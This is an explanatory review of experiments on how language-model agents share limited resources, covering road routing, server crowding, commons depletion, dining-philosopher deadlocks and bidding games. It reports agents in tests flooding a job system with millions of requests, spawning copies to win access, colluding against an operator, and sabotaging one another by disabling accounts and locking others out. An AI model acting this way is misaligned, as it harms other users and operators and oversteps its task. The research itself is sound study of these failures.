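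On the roads, giving agents different messages could shorten trips. In groups of 20, the researchers warned some agents and gave the others yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of agents given only travel times choose the less crowded road, compared with about 4% of those warned. If 30% of the agents receive the warning, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. When information was late, Krall and colleagues' simulated drivers also did better if only some of them received it.

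The paid human participants, in 12 groups of 20, needed no such arrangement. They averaged 62 minutes whether they received travel times or the warning, about what they would have averaged by tossing coins. Some usually followed the advice and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced out, whereas almost every GPT agent avoided it.

When people shared the roads with agents, they learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups of five people and 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. This difference would matter to anyone who had sent an agent in their place, but it can't be seen in the whole group's average of 71 minutes.

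This experiment may exaggerate the effect of a warning, because every prompt, including those without a warning, asked the agents to consider how others might react. The server experiment had no such instruction, and its success record contained nothing about other agents' intentions. Crowding appeared in both experiments, so agents can crowd without predicting what others will do.

### Inputs that fail to separate agents

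Copies of one model coordinate better when they need to make the same choice than when they need to make different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single game against copies of themselves, with no communication. In two-player games that reward making the same choice, most models scored above the level expected from independent play. In games that reward making different choices, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible score. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better across nearly all the two-player games, but the researchers did not test them in larger teams.

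Distinct inputs help only if they differ in the part the model uses. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents a task that went best if a third of them took part. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long number of the kind databases attach to records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if the identifier fell in the lowest third of possible values, although nobody had told them to use it.

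Choosing by identifier worked about as well as independent random choice when each agent had its own random identifier. When all four agents in a group shared one, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A common type of identifier begins with the time it was created. Four of these created in the same millisecond are different, but they start with the same digits and all fall in the lowest third of the possible range. With these identifiers, over 90% of the agents took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem, but more than 60% of the groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

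*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested 11 agents in the minority game, in which the less crowded side wins. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

Their model of the game shows why the stronger agents' advantage can reverse. In one example, 60% of the weaker agents lean towards one side, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with 80% probability. If there are 75 weaker agents and 25 stronger ones, the weaker agents give their side a surplus of 15, and the stronger agents give the other side the same surplus. If the share of stronger agents is any higher, the side they favour becomes the crowded one. In the experiment, the advantage disappeared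 when stronger agents made up about 13% of the group. The model predicted 14%, but with only 11 agents the prediction had a range of 7% to 25%.

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage, and few choices in the logs followed the number. The Haiku agents in the server experiment also ignored their random numbers.

Developers can avoid this uncertainty by making the random draw in ordinary code. Mori and Johnson propose that a language model set the probability of sending a request and a conventional program make the draw. Jitter similarly randomises the timing of retries. Developers can also give agents different roles. In tests reported in *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents acting on the same observation picked the same target, or the same station in a cooking game. Dividing the work according to the current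 situation avoided this without requiring the agents to predict one another.

### Overload compared with coin flips

In Mori and Johnson's experiments, three or four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource. An agent scores a point if it requests and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it loses a point. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

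Coin flips are a demanding standard because the scoring rewards agents for requesting more often than half the time. An agent gains by requesting if at most one of the other three does, and by holding back only if all three request. If the others toss coins, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, so requesting is the better choice. The two options become equally good when each agent requests about 65% of the time, and the resource is then overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what independent, selfish players would do, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

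Mori and Johnson caution that their 43 runs varied several factors at once, including the number of agents, the capacity, the personality described in the prompt and the method of adding randomness. These may partly explain the difference between larger and smaller models, for which the paper gives no margins of error. The overload rate of 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a category of 42 agents that, on average, added to an overload in only 21% of rounds. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, with at least three of the four agents requesting each time, that average would be at least 24% even if the other 23 agents never added to an overload. The two figures may come from different runs.

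Most of the models are also old. The smaller models were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results are weak evidence about current models, although the server experiment shows that newer ones can still crowd.

The personality prompts had a larger effect than model size. With three agents and a capacity of one, agents described as optimists overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, trend-followers in 81%, and cautious agents in 25%. Independent choices could explain the optimists' result, since three agents that each request the resource 80% of the time would overload it in 90% of rounds. By the study's measure, the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated. The shared prompt probably raised each agent's average demand, and giving the agents distinct random numbers would not help unless it also lowered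 that average.

### Two kinds of diversity

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that using different models makes overload worse under scarcity, although diversity looks like an obvious remedy for crowding among identical agents. The experiment uses seven agents on very small, old models, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model receives the number of requests in recent rounds as a string of digits and predicts the next digit, without reasoning about the game. A separate program adds up the probabilities of all the digits that do not exceed capacity, and the total is the agent's chance of making a request.

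Each agent also has a "disposition", a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how far it follows its model's prediction or does the opposite. In the versions with learning, the program adjusts this setting and leaves the model unchanged. Johnson compared five kinds of population:

- agents that request independently, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents
- identical models with learning
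- different models without learning
- different models with learning
- different models with learning that can also sense and join groups of similar agents

When capacity was less than about half the population, the independent agents caused the fewest overloads and the identical models with learning caused the most. Above that point, different models with learning did best and hardly ever overloaded the resource. The crossover stayed near half the population with 11 and 15 agents.

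Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the groups that act together. The seven agents in the last version usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one agent on its own. Either bloc alone causes an overload when capacity is two, but a capacity of four has room for one bloc and the single agent.

The finding that diversity does harm depends on which populations are compared. Johnson describes the best population under scarcity as identical models, but that population's agents make random draws with the right probability built in. Replacing them with different models both adds diversity and removes that calibration. Among populations that learn, the identical models did worse than the different ones. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to install identical, cheap software. That would work if the software made calibrated random draws, but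 identical software that learned from past demand would be the worst choice of the five.

Giving agents distinct inputs creates a different kind of diversity from having them respond differently to the same input. Ezaki and colleagues kept the model the same and varied a number unrelated to demand. How the model used the number determined the average share of requests sent to each server, and separate numbers made the individual choices nearly independent. In Johnson's experiment, all the agents received the same history of demand but responded to it differently. Nothing ensures that such responses add up to the available capacity, and agents that respond similarly still herd.

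Scarcity does not explain the difference between the two results. Server A had room for six of nine agents, which is on the abundant side of Johnson's crossover. In the task with identifiers, only a third of the agents were supposed to take part, yet separate random numbers still brought the groups close to independent choice.

Models from different companies may also make similar choices. In an exploratory comparison in the identifier study, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of identifiers, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently. A group that mixed these models could therefore still choose almost unanimously if its members shared an identifier, although Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

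## Overuse and deadlock among language-model agents

When the agents in the server experiments crowded onto one server, the loss of capacity lasted only until the next round, when both servers could process as many jobs as before. Roads are similar, since a traffic jam today does not reduce a road's capacity tomorrow.

A stock is different because what agents take today reduces what is there tomorrow. In a fishery, a large catch leaves fewer fish to breed, so there are fewer to catch later. AI agents also use some stocks, such as a company's monthly spending limit for its coding agents. Money that one agent spends on tokens on the 3rd is not available to the others on the 25th. But the limit resets each month however much is left, whereas a fishery with few fish recovers slowly or not at all.

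### Four households and one energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested how language models manage a shared energy reserve that recovers like a fishery. Four copies of one model each run a household with its own battery. Each household has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it is usually 2.75 kWh short. It can request the difference from the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. The grid supplies any remaining shortfall at a high price. The agents can't communicate and have no record of one another's requests.

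The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it gains

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r the renewal rate. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full. It is largest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. Heavy use gradually lowers K.

The four households together are short 11 kWh a night. With r = 0.733, peak renewal is also 11 kWh, so the ratio of demand to peak renewal is 1. With r = 0.611, peak renewal is 9.17 kWh and the ratio is 1.2. The researchers changed only this ratio. The table shows the average shortfall below the half-full level over 24 rounds, as a share of that level. Zero means the reserve never ended a round less than half full.

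| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The average round in which this happened ranged from 14 to 20, depending on the model. Households took more than 90% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run. An empty reserve does not renew itself, so it could recover only if the households contributed their surplus, and they did not contribute enough.

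The households could have avoided this with a small cut in electricity use. At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak renewal by about 1.8 kWh a night, so the reserve would have lasted if each household had used roughly half a kilowatt-hour less a night.

The good results up to a ratio of 1 do not prove that the agents were holding back, because a household would get the same results by storing its whole surplus and requesting its exact shortfall every night, without considering the reserve. At a ratio of 1.2, this rule empties the reserve in about round 14 and produces an average shortfall of about 0.58. Grok's averages were 14.3 and 0.576, so its agents behaved almost exactly as if they were following the rule.

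### Short-sightedness or free-riding

An agent could drain the reserve because it is free-riding, leaving others to save, or because it gives too little weight to its own future. To separate these explanations, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do. Both calculations assume that drawing a kilowatt-hour from the grid costs a household twice as much as cutting its use by a kilowatt-hour, and that costs in later rounds count for less.

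In the first calculation, a single planner chooses one policy for all four households to minimise their combined cost. In the second, each household minimises only its own cost, and the researchers look for an approximate user equilibrium.

If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, a loss counts about half as much when it comes 14 rounds later. With this weight, both the planner and the self-interested households sustain the reserve at every ratio in the table. A self-interested household has a reason to use less because it will need the reserve itself. Its share of the necessary saving is about 0.5 kWh a night, while an empty reserve would leave it 2.75 kWh short every night.

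If each round counts only 90% as much as the one before, a loss about seven rounds away counts half as much as an immediate one. With this discounting, the self-interested households overdraw the reserve, with average shortfalls of 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. These shortfalls are close to Grok's, and the other two models' results match those of slightly more patient households. In these calculations, self-interested households drain the reserve only if they also give little weight to later rounds.

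The agents' instructions support this reading. The researchers told each agent to keep its own service operating throughout the run and warned that drawing heavily on the reserve would lower future capacity for everyone, "including you". By draining the reserve, the agents worked against their assigned goal.

But free-riding could still be a factor. At the 90% weight, the planner still preserves the reserve because it accounts for the harm depletion does to all four households. Impatience therefore does harm here only when combined with self-interest.

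The results also don't show that the agents weighed the future and discounted it. The rule of requesting the exact shortfall every night involves no planning and fits Grok's behaviour about as well. In another test, renewal was faster and demand was higher, so the ratio stayed at 1.2. The models' average shortfalls were 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.19 for self-interested households at the 90% weight. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each explain the depletion.

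At a ratio of 1.2, more reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. The researchers tested only one objective, so it is unknown whether the agents would have saved the reserve if asked to serve the whole group.

### Fishing agents

The best-known earlier experiment on this problem is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the agents can catch a total of 50 tonnes a month, or 10 tonnes each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

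The agents chose their catches privately, then learned what everyone had caught and discussed it. The instructions were meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. When the better models could not talk, they overused the resource by 22% more.

Piatti and colleagues also tested adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Resources then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers relate this to the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the sustainable limit, so some of the benefit may have come from the agents not having to calculate it.

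In another test, one newcomer had instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and the share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. A selfish objective can therefore do harm, although most of the models failed even without one.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to weak reasoning about long-term effects. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites later work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a common pool better than short-sighted ones.

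Models newer than those in the original experiment can also fail. *Theory of Scene* includes a version of GovSim with a 2026 model from the Qwen family and no communication. The agents had instructions to maximise their long-run harvest, yet the resource lasted only 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average, or about three rounds. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do raised this to 32%, because an agent that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take its share first.

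The resource lasted 85% of the time when the researchers asked each agent to work out whether the others were using the same pool and, if so, how to divide it. The agents' objective was the same in all these tests, so their failures came at least partly from how they reasoned about it.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a fishery where agents could talk to each other. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out if its catch and savings ran short. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. When the lake's capacity shrank during the game, so that supply on average only just matched demand, this fell to 20%. As with the energy reserve, the agents did much better when supply was well above demand.

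Rehm also let agents write binding laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without any agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, although this could be chance given the number of comparisons in the study. When fish were scarce, the laws made little difference. The agents often proposed removing a member to reduce demand, but nearly always voted against it when they could see who would be removed.

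The wording of the instructions strongly affected such votes. In a separate test with a fixed law, adding one sentence could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. This test measured votes, not catches, so it does not show that a similar sentence would make agents fish less.

### The dining philosophers

Agents can also fail to use a resource even when there is enough of it, because each holds something that another needs. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. The standard example, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965, has five philosophers at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each then waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding, and nobody eats until someone puts a fork down.

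*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. An agent with two forks eats and then automatically releases both. A run lasts up to 30 steps and counts as deadlocked if every fork is held but no agent has two, or if time runs out before every agent has eaten enough.

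The standard instructions asked the agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's total meals and share them fairly. The table shows the results of 20 to 30 runs per condition in which the agents did not communicate.

| Agent | Deadlock when all act at once | Meals per step when all act at once | Deadlock when acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
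| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

These deadlocks are miscoordination because the agents had a common objective. Acting in turn usually prevents them because each agent can see which forks the previous agents have taken. Claude and Grok failed when acting in turn, but this was because they waited too often and ran out of time. Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini.

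Random agents deadlocked least often, since independent random choices seldom all match. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok served about 50% more meals than the random agents, so a lower deadlock rate does not always mean better service. The samples are also small, and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate of 25% has a margin of error from 11% to 47%, which overlaps the range for random agents.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. All the agents still acted at the same time.

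| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Goal removed from the instructions | 100% | 0 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
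| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages was not enough, because the agents all announce their plans at the same time, before reading each other's. Further rounds let them revise their plans before acting. This worked even though the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time, but it took four to five times as many model calls. Giving the agents a record of the last few steps did not help noticeably.

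The most productive method with five philosophers was to have even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This prevents a complete deadlock, which can occur only when all five hold the fork on the same side.

Asking agents to predict what their neighbours would do also worked well, unlike in the fishery. But the instruction also advised them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to take a fork at once, so the improvement may owe as much to that advice as to the predictions. The instruction to wait sometimes prevented deadlock too, but the group served fewer meals than random agents did.

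Deadlock became rarer with ten philosophers because it requires all ten to hold one fork each. Meals per agent also rose almost fourfold, so the larger group reduced the problem rather than just hiding it.

The experiment shows that a common goal does not prevent deadlock. It did not include an instruction to be selfish, so it does not show whether agents that wanted only their own meals would do worse.

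### Vehicles that block a junction

Autonomous vehicles can deadlock in the same way. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes four vehicles that enter a junction from different directions. Each vehicle needs the space occupied by the one in front of it, so none can move.

*A-DRIVE* (2022) lists other places where deadlock can happen, including single-track lanes and construction zones. Good coordination rules do not always prevent it. On a long single-track lane, two vehicles may be out of range of each other's sensors and radios until they meet in the middle, and at least one then has to back up.

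A deadlock requires four conditions, which *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) applies to vehicles at a junction:

- Only one vehicle can use a space at a time.
- A vehicle keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- Nobody can take it away.
- The vehicles wait for one another in a circle.

The first condition cannot be removed, since two vehicles in the same space would collide. The paper therefore prevents circular waiting. A vehicle needs permission from the others before it enters the junction, and it withdraws its request if it learns of an earlier one. Request times determine which vehicle goes first, much as the philosophers' numbers determine which fork each takes first. Both rules need a value that differs between participants and that they all interpret in the same way.

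Vehicles have a harder time getting out of a deadlock than the dining philosophers, who can put down a fork in one step. A car stuck in a junction has to reverse, and there may be another car behind it. Software agents are usually more like the philosophers. If two coding agents each lock a file that the other needs, one can release its file immediately, unless it first has to undo a half-finished change.

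### Bidding for shares

If a resource can be split into any amounts, its operator can let agents bid for shares. The mathematician Frank Kelly described a simple way to do this in 1997. Each agent makes a bid and pays it, and the operator divides the resource in proportion to the bids:

agent's share = (its own bid ÷ total of all bids) × capacity.

The shares always add up to the capacity, so the agents cannot overuse it. They can still bid more than they need to.

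Suppose that two agents compete for one unit of computing power, and each values the whole unit at 2. If they bid x and y, the first agent's profit is

2x/(x + y) − x.

If both bid 0.5, each gets half the unit, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. This is the user equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the unit but makes a profit of 0.9. But each then has a reason to outbid the other. An agent that raises its bid to about 0.35 gets more than three quarters of the unit and a profit of about 1.2, while the other's profit falls to about 0.35.

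Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested how Gemini Pro plays this game under different instructions. Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit reached the selfish equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

In a third set of instructions, the researchers told the agents to seek the highest total profit over ten rounds. They explained that lowering all bids by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged and save everyone money. They advised each agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match the other agent's low bids, and punish exploitation with a high bid.

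The agents then cooperated. In one run, the first agent lowered its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first got only a third of the unit but made a profit of 0.57, more than the 0.50 it had made before. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that the other agent would probably match it and that each would then make 0.90.

Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when they play many rounds and are told that both sides can gain. But in the bidding game, the instructions gave the agents almost the whole strategy, so the experiment mainly shows that they could follow it.

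In this example, "cooperation" benefits the two agents only by reducing what they pay the operator. They receive the same shares at low bids as at high ones, so they make no better use of the computing power. If the operator's revenue matters, this is closer to collusion among buyers. When agents value a resource differently, selfish bidding can also reduce the total value they get from it, though never below three quarters of the maximum.

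Cooperation broke down near the end of a second game, in which two agents acted as firms choosing how much to produce, and low output raised both firms' profits. The agents had settled on low output by the fifth of ten rounds, but one began to produce more in the ninth and made the most profitable selfish choice in the last, when the other could no longer retaliate.

Larger groups also cooperated when each agent could see every other agent's action. When agents could see only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. Customers of a commercial AI service usually can't see either the individual actions or the total.

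## Which mechanisms carry over from vehicles to AI agents

Drivers crowd roads and language models crowd simulated servers, but the resemblance does not prove that the causes are the same. A traffic jam might depend on something that software lacks, such as cars that take up space. A better test is to identify the conditions behind each failure among vehicles and check whether AI agents meet them. Four premises matter most:

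- Capacity is limited, so demand can approach or exceed what a resource can serve.
- Each agent chooses for itself.
- Each agent's objective omits the cost of its choice to others.
- Agents share information or a way of deciding.

The transfer argument is that a failure carries over if the premises it depends on hold in both settings. Few failures depend on all four premises. The argument is an inference, and it shows only that a failure can occur among AI agents. How often the failure occurs and how severe it is depend on details such as how steeply delays rise with demand.

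### Traffic as a test of AI agents

Researchers already use traffic problems to study language models. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) places agents in repeated routing games with Braess's paradox, partly because these games have well-understood equilibria and allow comparison with human players. Johnson treats cars at a junction, electric vehicles at chargers and hospital monitors on a wireless channel as instances of one problem.

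*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* provides evidence both for and against using traffic to study coordination among AI agents. It draws lessons from its two-road experiment for any agents that share resources, and recommends testing whole populations as well as single agents. But the researchers also simulated drivers with a standard learning rule, which favours roads that have been faster in the past, and these drivers behaved quite differently from the GPT agents on identical roads. Without any report, about 56% of the simulated drivers were on the busier road on a typical day, compared with 98% of the GPT agents. Giving everyone the previous day's travel times for both roads worsened crowding among the simulated drivers, raising their figure to 94%, but reduced it among the GPT agents, lowering theirs to 73%.

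This suggests that the structure of a traffic problem, including who delays whom and by how much, carries over, but that predictions about how agents will respond may not. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) are also cautious in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They count self-driving cars as agents but regard language-model agents as a departure because of their general-purpose abilities, and they do not claim that the report's framework applies to narrower systems.

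### Testing the four failures

Local miscoordination requires only that agents choose separately and have incomplete information about one another. It can happen even when they share an objective, as the Trento shuttles do. Several AI agents working on one project meet both conditions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and a shared code repository. In groups of 80, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but merged very few of them. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet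 5 merged a high share of their changes while also doing real work on shared files.

Unlike the Trento shuttles, these agents could exchange messages, but the older models still interfered with each other, so a communication channel is not enough to prevent coordination failures. The newer models did better, which fits what Hammond and colleagues expect, that miscoordination will decrease as AI systems improve.

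Avoidable congestion requires limited capacity, separate choices and objectives that ignore the effects on others. Deployed agents often meet these conditions, since a user who asks for a bug fix seldom mentions the other customers on the same server. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

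Anthropic attributes this flood to the similarity of the agents. Similarity probably made it worse, but the omitted cost could have caused it on its own. If the system takes requests as they arrive, an agent that asks more often is more likely to get the next free place, whatever the others do. Evidence from deployed services is weaker. Traffic from GitHub's coding agents exceeded a rate limit in February 2026, but conventional software may have sent many of the requests.

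Free-riding requires the same conditions as congestion, plus something to take without giving anything in return, such as an open resource or capacity that others leave unused. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages to train language models, are a close counterpart to robotaxis that wait at a free kerb. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that competed to download from small code-hosting sites and accidentally overloaded some of them. The developers got the data, but the sites and their visitors were harmed. However, crawlers usually follow fixed rules, so the free-riders here are the developers, not the language models.

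Agents can also free-ride inside a company. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a fixed pool of credits for an online service, reset daily. Each agent has a reason to spend credits on its own task and none to save them. The pool runs out early, and even the agents that used little have to stop. Separate customer quotas prevent this between companies because one customer cannot use another's tokens, although one customer can still slow another's requests.

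Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that their results on the shared energy reserve also apply to shared computing power and rate-limited services. The comparison fits budgets, which run down with use, better than servers, whose capacity does not. The experiment is weak evidence of free-riding, because short-sightedness could also explain the results.

Herding requires limited capacity, separate choices, and either shared information or a shared way of deciding. It does not depend on omitted costs, because in the server experiment even agents that cared only about their own jobs would have done better to leave the crowded server.

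Copies of one model differ less in how they decide than human drivers do. In the road experiment, people's tendencies to take the less crowded road had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these habits lasted throughout the session. For GPT agents, the standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.09, about what chance would produce if all the agents had the same tendency.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether such shared tendencies were enough to explain the unused capacity in their server experiment. They estimated the probability of each choice from some groups of agents, then used those probabilities to predict the results of other groups, assuming that every agent chose independently. Across the 34 conditions in which choices varied, the predicted average differed from the actual one by only 0.056 jobs. The agents could therefore crowd a server without imitating one another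 or exchanging signals.

Anthropic reports similar behaviour in open-ended tasks. When 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. The company expects more variety in ordinary use, because agents will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Herding is therefore most likely when many copies of one model face the same situation, for example when a server recovers or a price drops.

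| Failure | What it requires | Do deployed AI agents meet these conditions? | Direct evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local miscoordination | Separate choices and incomplete information about others | Yes, when several work on one project | Conflicting code changes in Anthropic's tests | Carries over, but newer models reduce it |
| Congestion | Limited capacity, separate choices and omitted costs | Often | A flooded job queue in a test, and incidents at GitHub with uncertain causes | Carries over, but providers can contain it |
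| Free-riding | The same as congestion, plus free or pooled access | On open websites and in shared budgets, less so on metered services | Overloaded code-hosting sites, and simulated commons with more than one explanation | Carries over in part |
| Herding | Limited capacity, separate choices, and shared information or a shared way of deciding | Yes, when copies of a model face the same situation | Server and road experiments with current models | Carries over, and may be worse than among human drivers |

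### Differences between roads and compute

A company that runs a model can measure, queue or refuse any request, whereas a city can seldom refuse a car, and a car that cannot enter one street takes up space on another. Rejecting a request takes the server little work, unless the program sends it again. Server queues also don't block junctions, so some of the worst effects of traffic jams have no direct equivalent. But a provider controls only its own service, and the customers it refuses may all move to a competitor and overload its servers.

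Providers can also expand capacity or move work elsewhere. GitHub ended its February incident by raising a limit, while a city may need years to widen a road. Providers can make these changes easily only while they have spare machines, because new chips and data centres take much longer to add.

Distance matters much less for software than for vehicles. A taxi 5 km away takes several minutes to reach a passenger, but a request can reach a distant data centre in a fraction of a second. Failures caused by distance, such as an idle taxi being just out of radio range of a waiting passenger, therefore mostly disappear. Location within the code still matters, because agents collide when they change the same file. The Opus 4.8 agents avoided collisions by staying in their own files, much as taxis might stay in their own districts.

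AI agents also learn differently from vehicles. In the two-route simulations, vehicles failed to settle because they were all adjusting to one another. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, which removes most of this instability but also takes away a way of correcting mistakes. In the groups of 20 that received the warning, GPT agents changed roads after 3% of slow trips, and after a fast trip they always went back to the crowded road. People who shared the roads with agents changed after 73% of slow trips and 22% of fast ones.

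New information can partly make up for this. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, nearly all the GPT agents took the emptier road the same day. At first this only moved the jam to that road, but over days 36 to 50 the average trip took between 67 and 74 minutes, down from 92. The vehicles trained by Psarou and colleagues needed thousands of simulated days to learn their routes. An operator can redirect language-model agents far more quickly, but a badly worded message can do harm just as quickly.

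Retries are also a bigger problem with AI agents than with taxis, because a program can repeat a failed request almost immediately and using few resources, whereas a taxi loses minutes and energy when it drives to a passenger who has already left. At GitHub, retries kept one service overloaded for hours after most of the site had recovered.

An agent can also start more agents, whereas a taxi company has to buy more cars. Suppose ten owners each have one agent, and a server picks one of their requests at random. Each owner has a 10% chance. If one agent starts nine copies of itself, its owner has 10 of the 19 requests and a 53% chance, and each other owner's chance falls to about 5%. If all the agents do the same, each owner is back at 10%, but the server has 100 requests to handle instead of ten. The copies are also likely to make the same choices as the original, so they increase herding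 as well as demand.

### Objectives set by developers and owners

In the calculation for Pigou's roads, efficiency depended on the number of separate objectives, not the number of vehicles. The same reasoning applies to a busy server. On Epoch AI's rack of chips with 1,200 users, one more user adds a total of 1.8 seconds of delay across all users. If the users are agents and one company owns 600 of them, it bears 0.9 seconds of this delay, while a company that owns 12 bears 0.018 seconds. The larger company therefore has a reason to postpone a request that isn't urgent, and the smaller one has almost none.

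Common ownership helps only if the owner includes this delay in the agents' objective. In the shared-credits example, one company owns every agent, yet the pool runs out because each agent works only on its own task. The company could tell its agents to save credits for urgent work, or use a program that ranks their requests. Either measure would still leave out the delay to other companies.

Copies of one model can work against each other when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. None had any information about the others at the start. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling each other's accounts or repeatedly shutting down each other's programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model,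 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

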